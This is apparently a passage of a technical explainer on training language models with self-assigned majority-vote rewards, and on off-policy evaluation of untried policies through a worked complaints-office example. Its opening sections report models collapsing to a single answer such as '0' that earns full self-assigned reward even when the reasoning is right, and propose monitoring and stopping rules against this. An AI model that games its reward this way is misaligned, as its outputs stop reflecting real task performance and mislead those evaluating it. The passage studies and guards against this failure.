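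*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a different model on science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first under majority voting but got worse after about 500 steps. By step 846, every solution printed in the paper ended in "0" and earned full reward. One of them correctly works out that a mixture needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gives 0 as its final answer, so the model could evidently still do the calculation. Someone who compared its reasoning with its final answer would have noticed the fault without an answer key.

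Counting how often the same final answer occurs across unrelated problems would also reveal both collapses. But it would not detect the error in the voting example if the model converged on a different plausible wrong answer for each problem.

### Following each problem separately

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such damage by tracking the share of correct solutions to each problem. They compared the average over the first three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with the average over the last five. Across three models and two sets of problems, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and stayed so. The share of correct solutions fell on another 21.6%, and the models learned to solve only 0.7%.

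Most of the degradation was in Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The figure was 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. None of the three models learned to solve more than 0.6% of the problems.

The definitions make it harder for a problem to count as learned than as degraded. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more. It counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points. A rise from 20% to 100% therefore does not count as learning. The categories also overlap, although the paper describes them as mutually exclusive. For example, a fall from 90% to 65% fits both "Degraded" and "Stable Always Right". Some changes, such as a fall from 75% to 57%, fit no category. Counting rises and falls of the same size would give a fairer comparison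 than the paper's ratio of 31 to 1.

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 100% on five problems, falls from 60% to zero on two and stays at zero on three. Its average rises from 47% to 50%, even though it can no longer solve two problems that it often solved before.

Lin and colleagues say that this happened to Llama on MATH-500, but their figures are inconsistent. The degraded problems lost 63 points of accuracy on average, which would lower overall accuracy by 34 points, and very few other problems could have improved to offset this loss. The per-problem figures imply a final accuracy of at most about 31%, yet they report that accuracy rose from 43.9% before training to 52.1%, and they don't explain the gap. The two measurements may use different samples or scoring, so the size of the damage in this model is uncertain.

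### The flip rate as a warning

When two answers have similar shares of the vote, chance decides which one wins, so the majority answer often changes from one vote to the next. In the voting example, two votes of 64 answers each would disagree about 30% of the time at the starting shares, but only about 1% of the time after one update. Lin and colleagues call the frequency of these changes the flip rate and propose it as a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

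In their runs, the flip rate typically rose early and then fell as the model settled on its answers, and test accuracy dropped only afterwards. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of solutions were correct while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it had fallen. They call the early period, when the model can still settle on the correct answer, the Correct-Answer Extinction Window, and on MATH-500 it lasted for about the first third of training. Once the model got worse at a problem, it rarely recovered.

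The paper defines its two main measures in more than one way:

| Measure | Definition | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of problems whose majority answer changed since the last step | No |
| Flip rate | For one problem, share of the last five steps at which the majority answer changed | No |
| Match rate | Share of problems whose majority answer is correct | Yes |
| Match rate | Share of solutions that agree with the majority answer | No |

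The per-problem flip rate is more useful for finding damage than the average over all problems, because a low average can hide a few problems that are still contested. The two match rates can move in opposite directions. In the voting example, agreement with the majority rises to 98% while the majority answer stays wrong.

Lin and colleagues also built a fix, TTRL-Guard, which changes training in three ways. It lowers the reward for a problem while the majority answer is flipping. (According to the abstract, this happens when the flip rate declines, but the formula lowers the reward most when the rate is highest.) While the answer is contested, TTRL-Guard gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested problem has settled, it skips most updates on that problem, but it never skips more than a quarter of all problems at one step.

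For Llama on MATH-500, the repair cut the share of degraded problems, including those with milder falls, from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.3%. The share of learned problems rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the repair mainly preserved what the model could already do.

The repair does not distinguish correct minority answers from wrong ones, and it cannot preserve a correct answer that the model never produces. When Lin and colleagues raised the weight on minority answers above the default, results got worse, which they attribute to rewarding wrong minority answers as well. They expect the method to work best on models that start with 30% to 70% accuracy, and to need retuning for new sets of problems.

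### When wrong votes do little harm

Other evidence is more favourable to self-labelling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) lists eight earlier comparisons in which majority voting achieved between 55% and 111% of the improvement from training with correct answers. The two highest figures come from models that trained on the test questions, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

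Their explanation is that a wrong label has little influence on the model's answer to its own problem. A training step computes a change to the shared weights, called a gradient, for each problem in a batch, then applies the sum of these changes. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether many of them push the weights in the same direction.

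Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong label and $B$ the number of problems in a batch. Let $\rho_g$ be the average similarity between the gradients that correct labels produce on two different problems, and $\rho_e$ the average similarity between the errors that wrong labels add. If the errors and the correct gradients are about equally large, the size of the sideways error relative to the correct update is $R$, where

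$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Suppose 40% of labels are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors have nothing in common ($\rho_e = 0$), the update points about 31 degrees away from the correct direction with 8 problems per batch and 14 degrees away with 256, and the angle keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors are as similar to one another as the correct gradients are, the angle is 24 degrees with 256 problems and never falls below about 22, however large the batch.

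For Qwen3-4B, Wilson and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.022 between correct gradients on problems where the majority was right. The similarity between voting errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. Across five models, the expected updates from voting and from correct answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

Another experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, deliberately reversed some of the correct rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the direction of the expected update intact. Reversing the same share by a consistent rule, starting with the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, cut the update's cosine with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. At about 30%, rule-based reversals made the update point away from the correct direction, while random reversals still did no harm.

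Self-labelling can therefore work when many votes are wrong, as long as the mistakes are specific to each problem. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail when a model applies the same misconception to many problems, or trains on the same problems until its errors on them accumulate.

In their own training run, voting even corrected some wrong majorities on problems that the model had not trained on, so these corrections must have come from training on other problems. After 20 steps, 13 of the 66 difficult problems that started with a wrong majority had a correct one, while 3 of the 68 that started with a correct majority had a wrong one.

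But the equivalence holds for single updates, and the run trained only one model, for 26 steps. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when the training labels came from voting, and to 84.5% when they were the correct answers. The errors at successive steps also shared a small component, so they built up slightly faster than independent errors would.

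Differences in training set-up may explain much of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, who used 8 problems per batch and went through MATH-500 thirty times. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step and did not finish one pass through their 29,000 problems. They found that in a batch of 8, a problem's own gradient accounted for 29.7% of the change in Llama-3.2-3B's output on that problem, compared with 0.83% in a batch of 64. Under Lin and colleagues' conditions, a wrong label could therefore strongly and repeatedly affect the model's output on its own problem. Neither paper tests this explanation, but repeating the Llama runs with larger batches and fresh problems, while tracking each problem, would test it.

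The collapse on DAPO began during the first pass through the problems, so repetition cannot explain it. Shafayat and colleagues found no collapse when they trained repeatedly on just 30 problems. They suggest that the model soon gave consistent answers to all 30 and had nothing more to learn, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which it can gain reward by making its answers more uniform. Larger batches also do not cancel the error of answering "1" to everything, because that error is common to all problems.

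The model's earlier training also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, majority voting helped only a model specialised in mathematics. They later trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning, and voting then helped that model too. They think the deciding factor is whether a model's reasoning supports its answers.

In another test, they replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong, while Llama did worse once half were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same no matter how many labels were wrong, so it did not reveal the decline.

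### Monitoring a self-training run

A team can start by recording, for each problem, the leading answer at every vote, its share and the runner-up's share. The training program already counts the votes, so the records require little more than storage. The team can then see which problems were once contested but have since settled, and which answers lost.

The votes alone do not show whether the model settled on the correct answer to a problem. Suppose a second problem reverses the starting shares of the voting example, so that the correct answer has 50% and a wrong one has 40%. The leading answer again rises to 60%, 69% and finally 98%, with the same chance of a flip at each stage. The two histories differ only in which answer is correct, and the votes don't contain that information, so no formula applied to them alone can tell the two problems apart.

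Before training, answers with more votes tend to be correct more often. Training then raises agreement whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so an agreement threshold that worked at the start may not work later.

The team therefore needs some problems with trusted answers, which it must never use as rewards. Some of these problems should stay outside the training set, to measure whether the model is improving overall. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used them to find a stopping point close to the best one on their other test sets. The team also needs trusted answers for some of the training problems, because the model can come to favor a wrong majority answer on those problems without losing accuracy elsewhere.

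Problems that were contested and then settled warrant a separate random check. If 12 of 60 sampled problems settled on a wrong answer, the estimated share is 20%, give or take about 10 points. If none did, the true share is probably below 5%. Estimating the accuracy on each problem also requires enough solutions. At 50% accuracy, the typical error is about 6 points with 64 solutions but 25 points with four, which is larger than the drop that Lin and colleagues count as degradation.

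The team should set its stopping rules before training starts. It could stop and return to an earlier checkpoint if any of these happens:

- Accuracy on the held-out problems falls below its best level by more than sampling error at two checks in a row.
- Among the training problems with trusted answers, clearly more fall by 20 points than rise by 20 points.
- One final answer spreads across unrelated problems.

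A jump in self-assigned reward or in distance from the original model is a reason to run these checks at once. If the reward has levelled off and held-out accuracy is flat, Rahman and colleagues think further training is unlikely to help. The final evaluation needs a separate set of trusted answers, because the team will have picked the checkpoint that looked best on the monitoring set.

After an alarm, a team can continue training with all labels taken from a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training can no longer change its own targets. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy as voting with the current model. Frozen labels may slow learning, since Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20 of their run they delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current labels. They also preserve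 all of the original model's wrong majority answers, so the team still has to check the settled problems against trusted answers.

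## Estimating an untried policy from logged decisions

Comparing a value function's forecasts with complete returns can't test the forecast for an action the system never takes, because the log contains no returns for that action. If the system occasionally takes the action at random, its log can supply them. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the return of one policy, the target policy, from records collected under another, the logging policy. A team can use OPE to estimate a new policy's return before adopting it, and to test the system's own forecast for that policy.

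In the complaints example, the office now makes the system choose at random between closing and referring in 10% of new cases. The system closes the rest, so it refers 5% of cases overall. The office wants to know the value of referring every case. The true value is 0.9, and the system's estimate is 0.36.

### Preparing the log

The office should define the target policy and the outcome before it looks at any results. The target policy is "refer every new complaint", and the outcome is the discounted reward per complaint, including any reward from the follow-up. The log has to record each case to its end, because filling in a missing follow-up reward with the system's own estimate would carry the system's error into the evaluation.

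The log also needs the probability with which the system chose each action, which is 0.05 for a referral and 0.95 for a closure. The program should record this probability when it makes the decision, because exploration rates and software versions change.

Coverage requires that, in every state the target policy would reach, the logging policy had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. When coverage is poor, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) advises teams to report intervals and delay deployment until they have more data. The estimators below also assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, and the random referrals guarantee this here.

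### Reweighting what happened

Importance sampling gives each logged episode a weight, equal to how much more likely its actions were under the target policy $\pi$ than under the logging policy $\pi_0$. The estimate is the average weighted return over $n$ episodes:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, G_i, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

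A closed case gets a weight of 0, because the target policy never closes. A referred case gets a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, because it represents itself and 19 similar cases that the system closed. With 1,000 episodes and 50 referrals, the estimate is $50 \times 20 \times 0.9 / 1000 = 0.9$.

The number of referrals varies by chance, typically by about seven. With 43 referrals the estimate would be 0.77, and with 57 it would be 1.03, which is more than any referral can return. The standard error is

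$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{1/0.05 - 1}{1000}} \approx 0.12$$

The system's estimate of 0.36 is more than four standard errors below 0.9, so even this noisy method contradicts it.

All of this noise comes from counting, since every referral returned exactly 0.9. Self-normalised importance sampling removes it by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

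With self-normalisation, extra referrals raise the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion, so the estimate is 0.9 whether the log contains 43 referrals or 57. The advantage shrinks as the returns vary more. If one follow-up in ten fails and returns nothing, the true value is 0.81, and the standard error is about 0.04 with self-normalisation and 0.12 without it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes the self-normalised form as biased but consistent, meaning that its bias disappears as the log grows.

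Per-decision importance sampling, a further refinement, uses the fact that later choices cannot affect earlier rewards. It weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k \le t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_0(a_k \mid s_k)}\right) r_t$$

This reduces noise when rewards arrive throughout an episode. It makes no difference in the complaints example, where the only choice comes before the only reward that counts.

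### How much evidence the weights leave

The effective sample size is a rough count of how many unweighted episodes would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

With 50 weights of 20 and 950 of zero, the effective sample size is $1000^2/20{,}000 = 50$, or 5% of the log. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, suggest discarding sets of estimated weights whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the data. The complaints log is at the upper threshold, but the office can still use it to answer its question because the error it has to detect is so large.

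An interval shows more directly whether the evidence is sufficient. The usual normal approximation gives 0.9 plus or minus 0.24. Jiang and Li also give a stricter interval, from Hoeffding's inequality, that holds for any distribution within a known range. If the weighted return ranges over a width $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is off by no more than

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

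A weighted return here lies between 0 and 18, so the 95% margin is 0.77 and the interval includes 0.36. The office would need about 2,000 episodes to exclude 0.36 by this standard. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use intervals based on a normal approximation.

Self-normalisation has the opposite problem of understating the uncertainty. All 50 referrals returned 0.9, so the standard error calculated from the data is zero. But 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which would lower the value of referring to 0.85.

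### When nobody recorded the probabilities

*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) points out that importance sampling may no longer be unbiased when the analyst has to estimate missing logging probabilities. Suppose half of 1,000 complaints are simple and half are complicated, and the system referred 9% of the simple ones and 1% of the complicated ones. Referring a simple complaint returns 0.9 and referring a complicated one returns nothing, so referring every case is worth 0.45 on average, slightly less than closing every case. An analyst who applies the overall referral rate of 5% to every case gives the 45 simple referrals and the 5 complicated ones the same weight of 20, and estimates the value at 0.81.

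The effective sample size would not reveal the mistake. With equal weights it is 50, while the correct weights of 11 and 100 give only 18.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured this problem for one-step decisions about whom to treat under a fixed budget. Li built the logs artificially from five datasets, so the true treatment probabilities were known. Importance sampling was off by more than 10% in 6% of settings when it used the true probabilities, and in 37% to 63% of settings when it used estimates. When the estimates came from cruder models of the logging policy, the effective sample size no longer gave useful warning of these errors. When Li used a single average rate for everyone, the settings where the effective sample size looked largest had the largest errors. The artificial logging policy was unusually hard to estimate,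 so the errors might be smaller with a simpler real one.

Weighting by estimated probabilities can also reduce sampling error. If the system's true probability of referring each case is 0.05 but it referred 43 out of 1,000, using the observed rate of 4.3% gives each referral a weight of 23.3 and the estimate is exactly 0.9. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to TD learning. If a policy picks two actions equally often but one appears twice as often in a batch, ordinary TD(0) gives that action two thirds of the weight. Correcting for the observed frequencies produced more accurate value functions in three simulated tasks. The correction works when the model of the logging policy can represent how the choices were made.

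### Five choices in a row

Importance weights multiply along an episode, so they quickly become impractical for long sequences. Suppose the target policy takes five actions in a row, each of which the logging policy takes 5% of the time. The whole sequence appears with probability $0.05^5$, about once in 3.2 million episodes, and its weight is 3.2 million.

A log of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly contain none that match the untried policy, so ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of zero and the self-normalised form divides by zero. About one such log in 3,200 contains a matching episode. If the true return is 0.9, the ordinary estimate from that log is about 2,900. The ordinary estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but no single log gives a useful answer.

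Whether another method can help depends on how the stages connect. If every case goes through all five stages regardless of earlier choices, the log has about 50 examples of the right action at each stage, and an estimator can chain them together. If a case reaches a stage only when every earlier action was right, the log has about 50 examples of the right first action, two or three of the second, and probably none of the rest.

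One way to chain logged decisions is to estimate an occupancy ratio, which compares how often the target policy would visit each state and action with how often they appear in the log. This avoids multiplying weights across the steps of an episode. But it requires solving an equation in which each ratio depends on the ratios for preceding states and actions, so it relies on an adequate state description.

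The office can avoid much of the difficulty by randomly assigning some episodes to the target policy from start to finish. If it assigns 5% of episodes this way, the five-step sequence has a weight of about 20 instead of 3.2 million. Van der Laan and colleagues collected some of their test data this way, drawing one policy at the start of each episode and following it to the end.

### Adding a value estimate

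Doubly robust estimation starts from a value estimate and uses the log to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Working backwards from the end of an episode, it computes

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio for that single step, $\hat Q$ is the value estimate supplied by the analyst, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. The result is unbiased if the logging probabilities are right, even when $\hat Q$ is wrong. If the probabilities are estimated, it is still right in the long run as long as either they or $\hat Q$ come from a correctly specified model.

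The office can use the estimates it wants to test as inputs. Each closed case then contributes 0.36. For a referred case, the calculation at the follow-up state gives $0.4 + (1 - 0.4) = 1$, so the case contributes $0.36 + 20 \times (0.9 - 0.36) = 11.16$. With 50 referrals in 1,000 cases, the average is $0.36 + 0.54 = 0.9$, with a standard error of 0.07 instead of the 0.12 from importance sampling. The average correction, 0.54, is the size of the system's value error. If the system's estimates were right, every correction in this example would be zero.

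The value estimate must come from different records than the ones used for the correction. Jiang and Li also warn that even a perfect $\hat Q$ removes only the noise from the choice of actions, so random rewards and transitions can still make the variance large. The ratios also still multiply over a long episode.

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs no logging probabilities at all. It starts with a value function of zero and repeatedly fits a new one to targets computed from the last:

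$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a')\right)^2$$

With a separate table entry for each state, the first round sets the follow-up state to 1, and the second sets referring to 0.9.

But FQE is a bootstrapping method, so it can have the same fault as the system it is meant to test. In an earlier version of the example, the system used one entry for both follow-up states and reopened files. Reopened files give a reward of 0.3 and arrive at a rate of 50 per 100 new complaints. If FQE uses the same description, the value of the shared entry settles at $(5 \times 1 + 50 \times 0.3)/55 \approx 0.36$ and the value of referring at 0.33. A system trained by TD on these records would agree with FQE, even though all 50 referrals in the log returned 0.9.

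| Method | What it needs besides coverage | Bootstraps? | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Logging probabilities | No | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Self-normalised | Logging probabilities | No | 0.90 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, with the system's values | Logging probabilities, values learned from other data | No | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| FQE, separate entries | An adequate state description | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
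| FQE, shared entry | An adequate state description, which is missing | Yes | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The last row has a small standard error because the error is the same in every sample. Supplying the faulty FQE values to the doubly robust formula would bring the estimate back to 0.9.

### Interpreting a disagreement

Before treating a gap between the two numbers as a value error, the office has to check that both use the same target policy, discount factor and mix of starting cases. The OPE estimate also assumes that present conditions will continue, but a follow-up department might work differently if it received 20 times as many cases.

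If the gap remains, the system's forecast for referring is wrong, and the office can then find out why training has not corrected it. Learning from the 50 random referrals by TD(0), with a step size of 0.1 and a separate entry for the follow-up state, would have raised the estimate for referring from 0.36 to about 0.88. If the estimate is still 0.36, perhaps a filter is discarding the random referrals before training. If it has settled at 0.33, the shared entry is the likely cause, and more referrals at the same rate will not help.

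If instead the random referrals started recently and the system has not yet trained on them, the error probably comes from the data loop. Training on the new referrals should close the gap, and repeating the comparison at later checkpoints will show whether it does.

Agreement with the system's forecast is harder to interpret than disagreement. An importance-sampling estimate that agrees with the forecast supports it only if the estimate's confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude errors that would change the decision. Agreement from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) adds little if FQE uses the same state description and network design as the system.

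### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. Among the methods the paper recommends, a hybrid that switches between FQE and a self-normalised doubly robust estimate came within 10% of the best result most often, 30% of the time. FQE alone did so 24% of the time, and the best pure importance-sampling method did so 5% of the time.

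The best method depended on the conditions. Long episodes hurt every method, but they hurt those that use importance weights most, which favoured methods like FQE. Poor estimates of the logging policy favoured them too. However, the hybrids did much better than FQE and similar methods when Voloshin and colleagues hid part of the state from the estimators. A team that suspects its state description is at fault should therefore not choose FQE just because it did well overall.

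FQE also has settings of its own, such as the size of the network and the learning rate, so a team may end up with dozens of candidate value functions. It is tempting to keep the one with the lowest squared TD error on held-out data. But if $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the expected target for $Q$, the average squared TD error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q - \mathcal{T}Q)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}\left(r + \gamma Q(s',\pi) \mid s,a\right)\right]$$

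The first term is the squared Bellman error. The second measures how much the target varies by chance. This variation depends on the candidate, so the criterion favours candidates whose values vary too little between states.

Suppose half of all follow-ups give a reward of 1 and the other half give 0, and the state on arrival reveals which. The true values of the two follow-up states are then 1 and 0, and the value of referring is 0.45. The squared TD errors of the true value function add up to 0.20 per referral on average, because the outcome of the first step is random. For a candidate that values the two follow-up states at 0.8 and 0.2, the total is only 0.11, so choosing the function with the lower total selects the wrong one.

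Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, proposed a selector called LSTD-Tournament that avoids the squaring. It multiplies a candidate's TD errors by the values of each candidate in turn, averages the products, and records the largest average in absolute terms:

$$L(Q_i) = \max_k \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_k(s,a)\left(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\right)\right]\right|$$

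The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. The true value function's TD errors average zero for every state and action, so they still average zero after the multiplication. The wrong candidate above has errors of −0.2 and +0.2 in the two follow-up states. These cancel in a plain average, but not once they are multiplied by the true values of 1 and 0.

The guarantee assumes held-out data, sufficient coverage and a true value function among the candidates. The last condition matters for self-reinforcing errors. If every candidate gives follow-up states and reopened files the same value, each one also multiplies their errors by the same number, so the errors cancel and the function that values referring at 0.33 would get a perfect score of zero. The candidates should therefore include some that use different state descriptions.

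Liu and colleagues tested the selector on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, with 15 candidates made by changing gravity or adding noise. The selector performed well across the environments, whereas some alternatives did better in one environment but failed badly in another. Van der Laan and colleagues later replaced the multipliers with differences between candidates and added a penalty that limits the influence of bad comparisons. Their guarantee holds even if every candidate is wrong and compares the chosen candidate with the best one available, but it requires a further condition on how the logged data relate to the target policy. In the main 60 Hopper settings, the average error in the policy's value was 1.8 with their method, 2.5 and 3.1 with two versions of LSTD-Tournament, and 6.8 with squared TD error.

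The results were much worse on 220 settings from DeepOPE, a benchmark with four simulated robots and 11 target policies for each. The tournament methods all chose value functions whose error averaged about 0.6 of the range between the best and worst policies, compared with 0.73 for squared TD error. Someone who knew that range and always guessed its midpoint would never be off by more than 0.5. All the candidates came from FQE, so part of the problem may be that few of them were good.

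### Picking the best policy

Li also tested how often OPE identifies the best of several policies, using either a single log or a separate log for each policy. With three candidates, a model of outcomes (the one-step counterpart of FQE) picked the best one 66–68% of the time and importance sampling did so 57–61% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With about seven closely matched candidates, the rates fell to 31–36%, compared with about 15% for guessing. Some picks counted as wrong may have been right, because Li had only a noisy estimate of which policy was best for three of the five datasets.

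Selecting policies by importance sampling also favored the one that was easiest to evaluate, choosing it up to 2.8 times as often as it was actually the best. Effective sample size helps little with this. In Li's tests, it distinguished risky logs from safe ones well, but it barely predicted which estimates were wrong among policies evaluated on the same log.

Choosing between close alternatives takes much more data than exposing a large error. In the complaints log, 1,000 episodes are enough to expose an estimate that is too low by 0.54. To reduce the standard error of ordinary importance sampling to 0.02, the office would need about 38,000 episodes at a referral rate of 5%, or about 8,000 at 20%. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) examines which additional data would most reduce the bias and variance of the estimate.

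Picking the policy with the highest estimate also overstates its value, as the maximum in Q-learning's target does. If 20 equally good policies have independent errors with a standard error of 0.12, the one with the highest estimate will seem about 0.22 better than it is. *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore lists as a standard assumption that the target policy is independent of the log used to evaluate it.

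A common partial remedy trains only the outcome model on separate data but still chooses the policy on the evaluation data. In Li's tests, this made the overestimate 16 to 36% larger in the eight settings with known effects. Learning the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92%. But each repeated split produces a different policy, so the result measures the learning procedure's average performance, not the value of one particular policy.

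### When the logging policy learned as it went

The calculations so far assume a fixed referral rate. Many systems instead adjust their referrals in response to earlier outcomes, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose a referral is worth 0.9 if the follow-up succeeds and 0 if it fails, and one follow-up in ten fails. Referring is then worth 0.81 on average. The system refers one case, and refers a second only if the first succeeds. With probability 0.1 the first referral fails and the average is 0. With probability 0.09 only the second fails and the average is 0.45, and with probability 0.81 both succeed and the average is 0.9. The expected average is 0.77, which is too low because the system stops referring after an initial failure and never collects the data that could raise the average. This is known as the hot stove effect.

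Importance sampling avoids this bias if the log records the probability used at each decision and that probability never reaches zero. The next case's weighted return then averages 0.81 regardless of what happened earlier. This average is no longer guaranteed if the estimate uses one average probability for the whole log.

The uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose the system refers half of the first 100 cases and 5% of the next 900. The first 100 cases alone give a standard error of about 0.09. Giving all 1,000 cases equal influence raises it to 0.11, because each referral among the last 900 has a weight of 20 instead of 2. If the referral rate depends on early outcomes, the amount of noise does too, so the estimate may not follow the normal distribution that the usual intervals assume.

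*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) and *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) address this with adaptive weighting, which gives less influence to cases recorded when the relevant action was rare. In the example, weighting each case by the inverse of its variance would lower the standard error to about 0.07. The extra weights can depend on the action probabilities at the time the case was recorded, but not on that case's outcome. Because chance outcomes early in the log affect those probabilities, some bias can return if the log is short.

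For repeated one-step decisions, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to the log, runs the target policy in it, and widens the interval for the policy's value to allow for errors in the simulator. The target policy can keep learning as it runs. The paper reports that existing OPE intervals for such policies frequently miss the true value more often than they should. The method still requires a known logging policy, so a system that adapts has to record its action probabilities as they change.

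## What logged decisions cannot show

Before the complaints office introduced random referrals, its system closed every case, so its log contained no referrals. No method could have estimated the value of referring from that log, however long it grew.

### An action that the log never contains

Suppose that in one world the follow-up gives a reward of 1, so referring is worth 0.9, and in another it gives nothing, so referring is worth 0. A system that closes every case produces the same log in both worlds, a list of closed cases that each returned 0.5. Any calculation on that log gives the same estimate $\hat V$ in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. If the true values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

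$$\max\left(|\hat V - v_1|,\ |\hat V - v_2|\right) \ge \frac{|v_1 - v_2|}{2}$$

Here the larger of the two errors is at least 0.45, and a million more closed cases would not lower that bound. Statisticians call a quantity like the value of referring unidentified. A program can still print a precise estimate of it, but the estimate depends on the program's starting values or on how the program extrapolates from closed cases.

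This log lets the office calculate only a range for the value of referring. If follow-up rewards lie between 0 and 1, referring is worth between 0 and 0.9. Closing is worth 0.5, which falls within that range, so the log does not show which is better. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the follow-up department's records show that at least 60% of its cases succeed, the lower limit rises to 0.54, which would favour referring before the system has referred any cases. This assumes that new complaints would do as well as the department's usual cases, which the office can check only by referring some.

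### Long episodes and shared features

Function approximation can make up for missing data when predictions look one step ahead. If values are a weighted sum of features, and the log covers every feature, a program can learn the weights and apply them to states that the log does not contain. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that this method can fail badly when predictions look many steps ahead.

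Each level of the example has $m$ ordinary states and one special state, where $m$ is half the number of features $d$. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state one level down, and the second leads to another ordinary state. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions equally often, which covers the features as evenly as possible, but it never contains the special state. Taking the first action in an ordinary state has the same value as the special state one level down. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states in a way that makes its value $\sqrt{m}$ times the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state on the same level. The special state's value therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ with each level up.

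With $m = 4$, the value doubles at each level. Over 20 levels, an average reward of about one in a million at the bottom becomes a value of 1 at the top, while an average of zero stays zero. Individual rewards are plus or minus 1, so telling these two averages apart takes on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion. Wang and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples for a horizon of $H$, even though a weighted sum of the features represents the values of every policy exactly.

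A good policy can be hard to learn from a log even when the log covers every state that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their log contains every state and action that any policy could reach, each at no less than a sixteenth of the rate at which any policy would reach it at a given step. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and every policy's true value function is one of them. Yet the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The log also contains states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Foster and colleagues say that the construction extends to evaluating a policy, and they prove a related result for logs that real policies produced.

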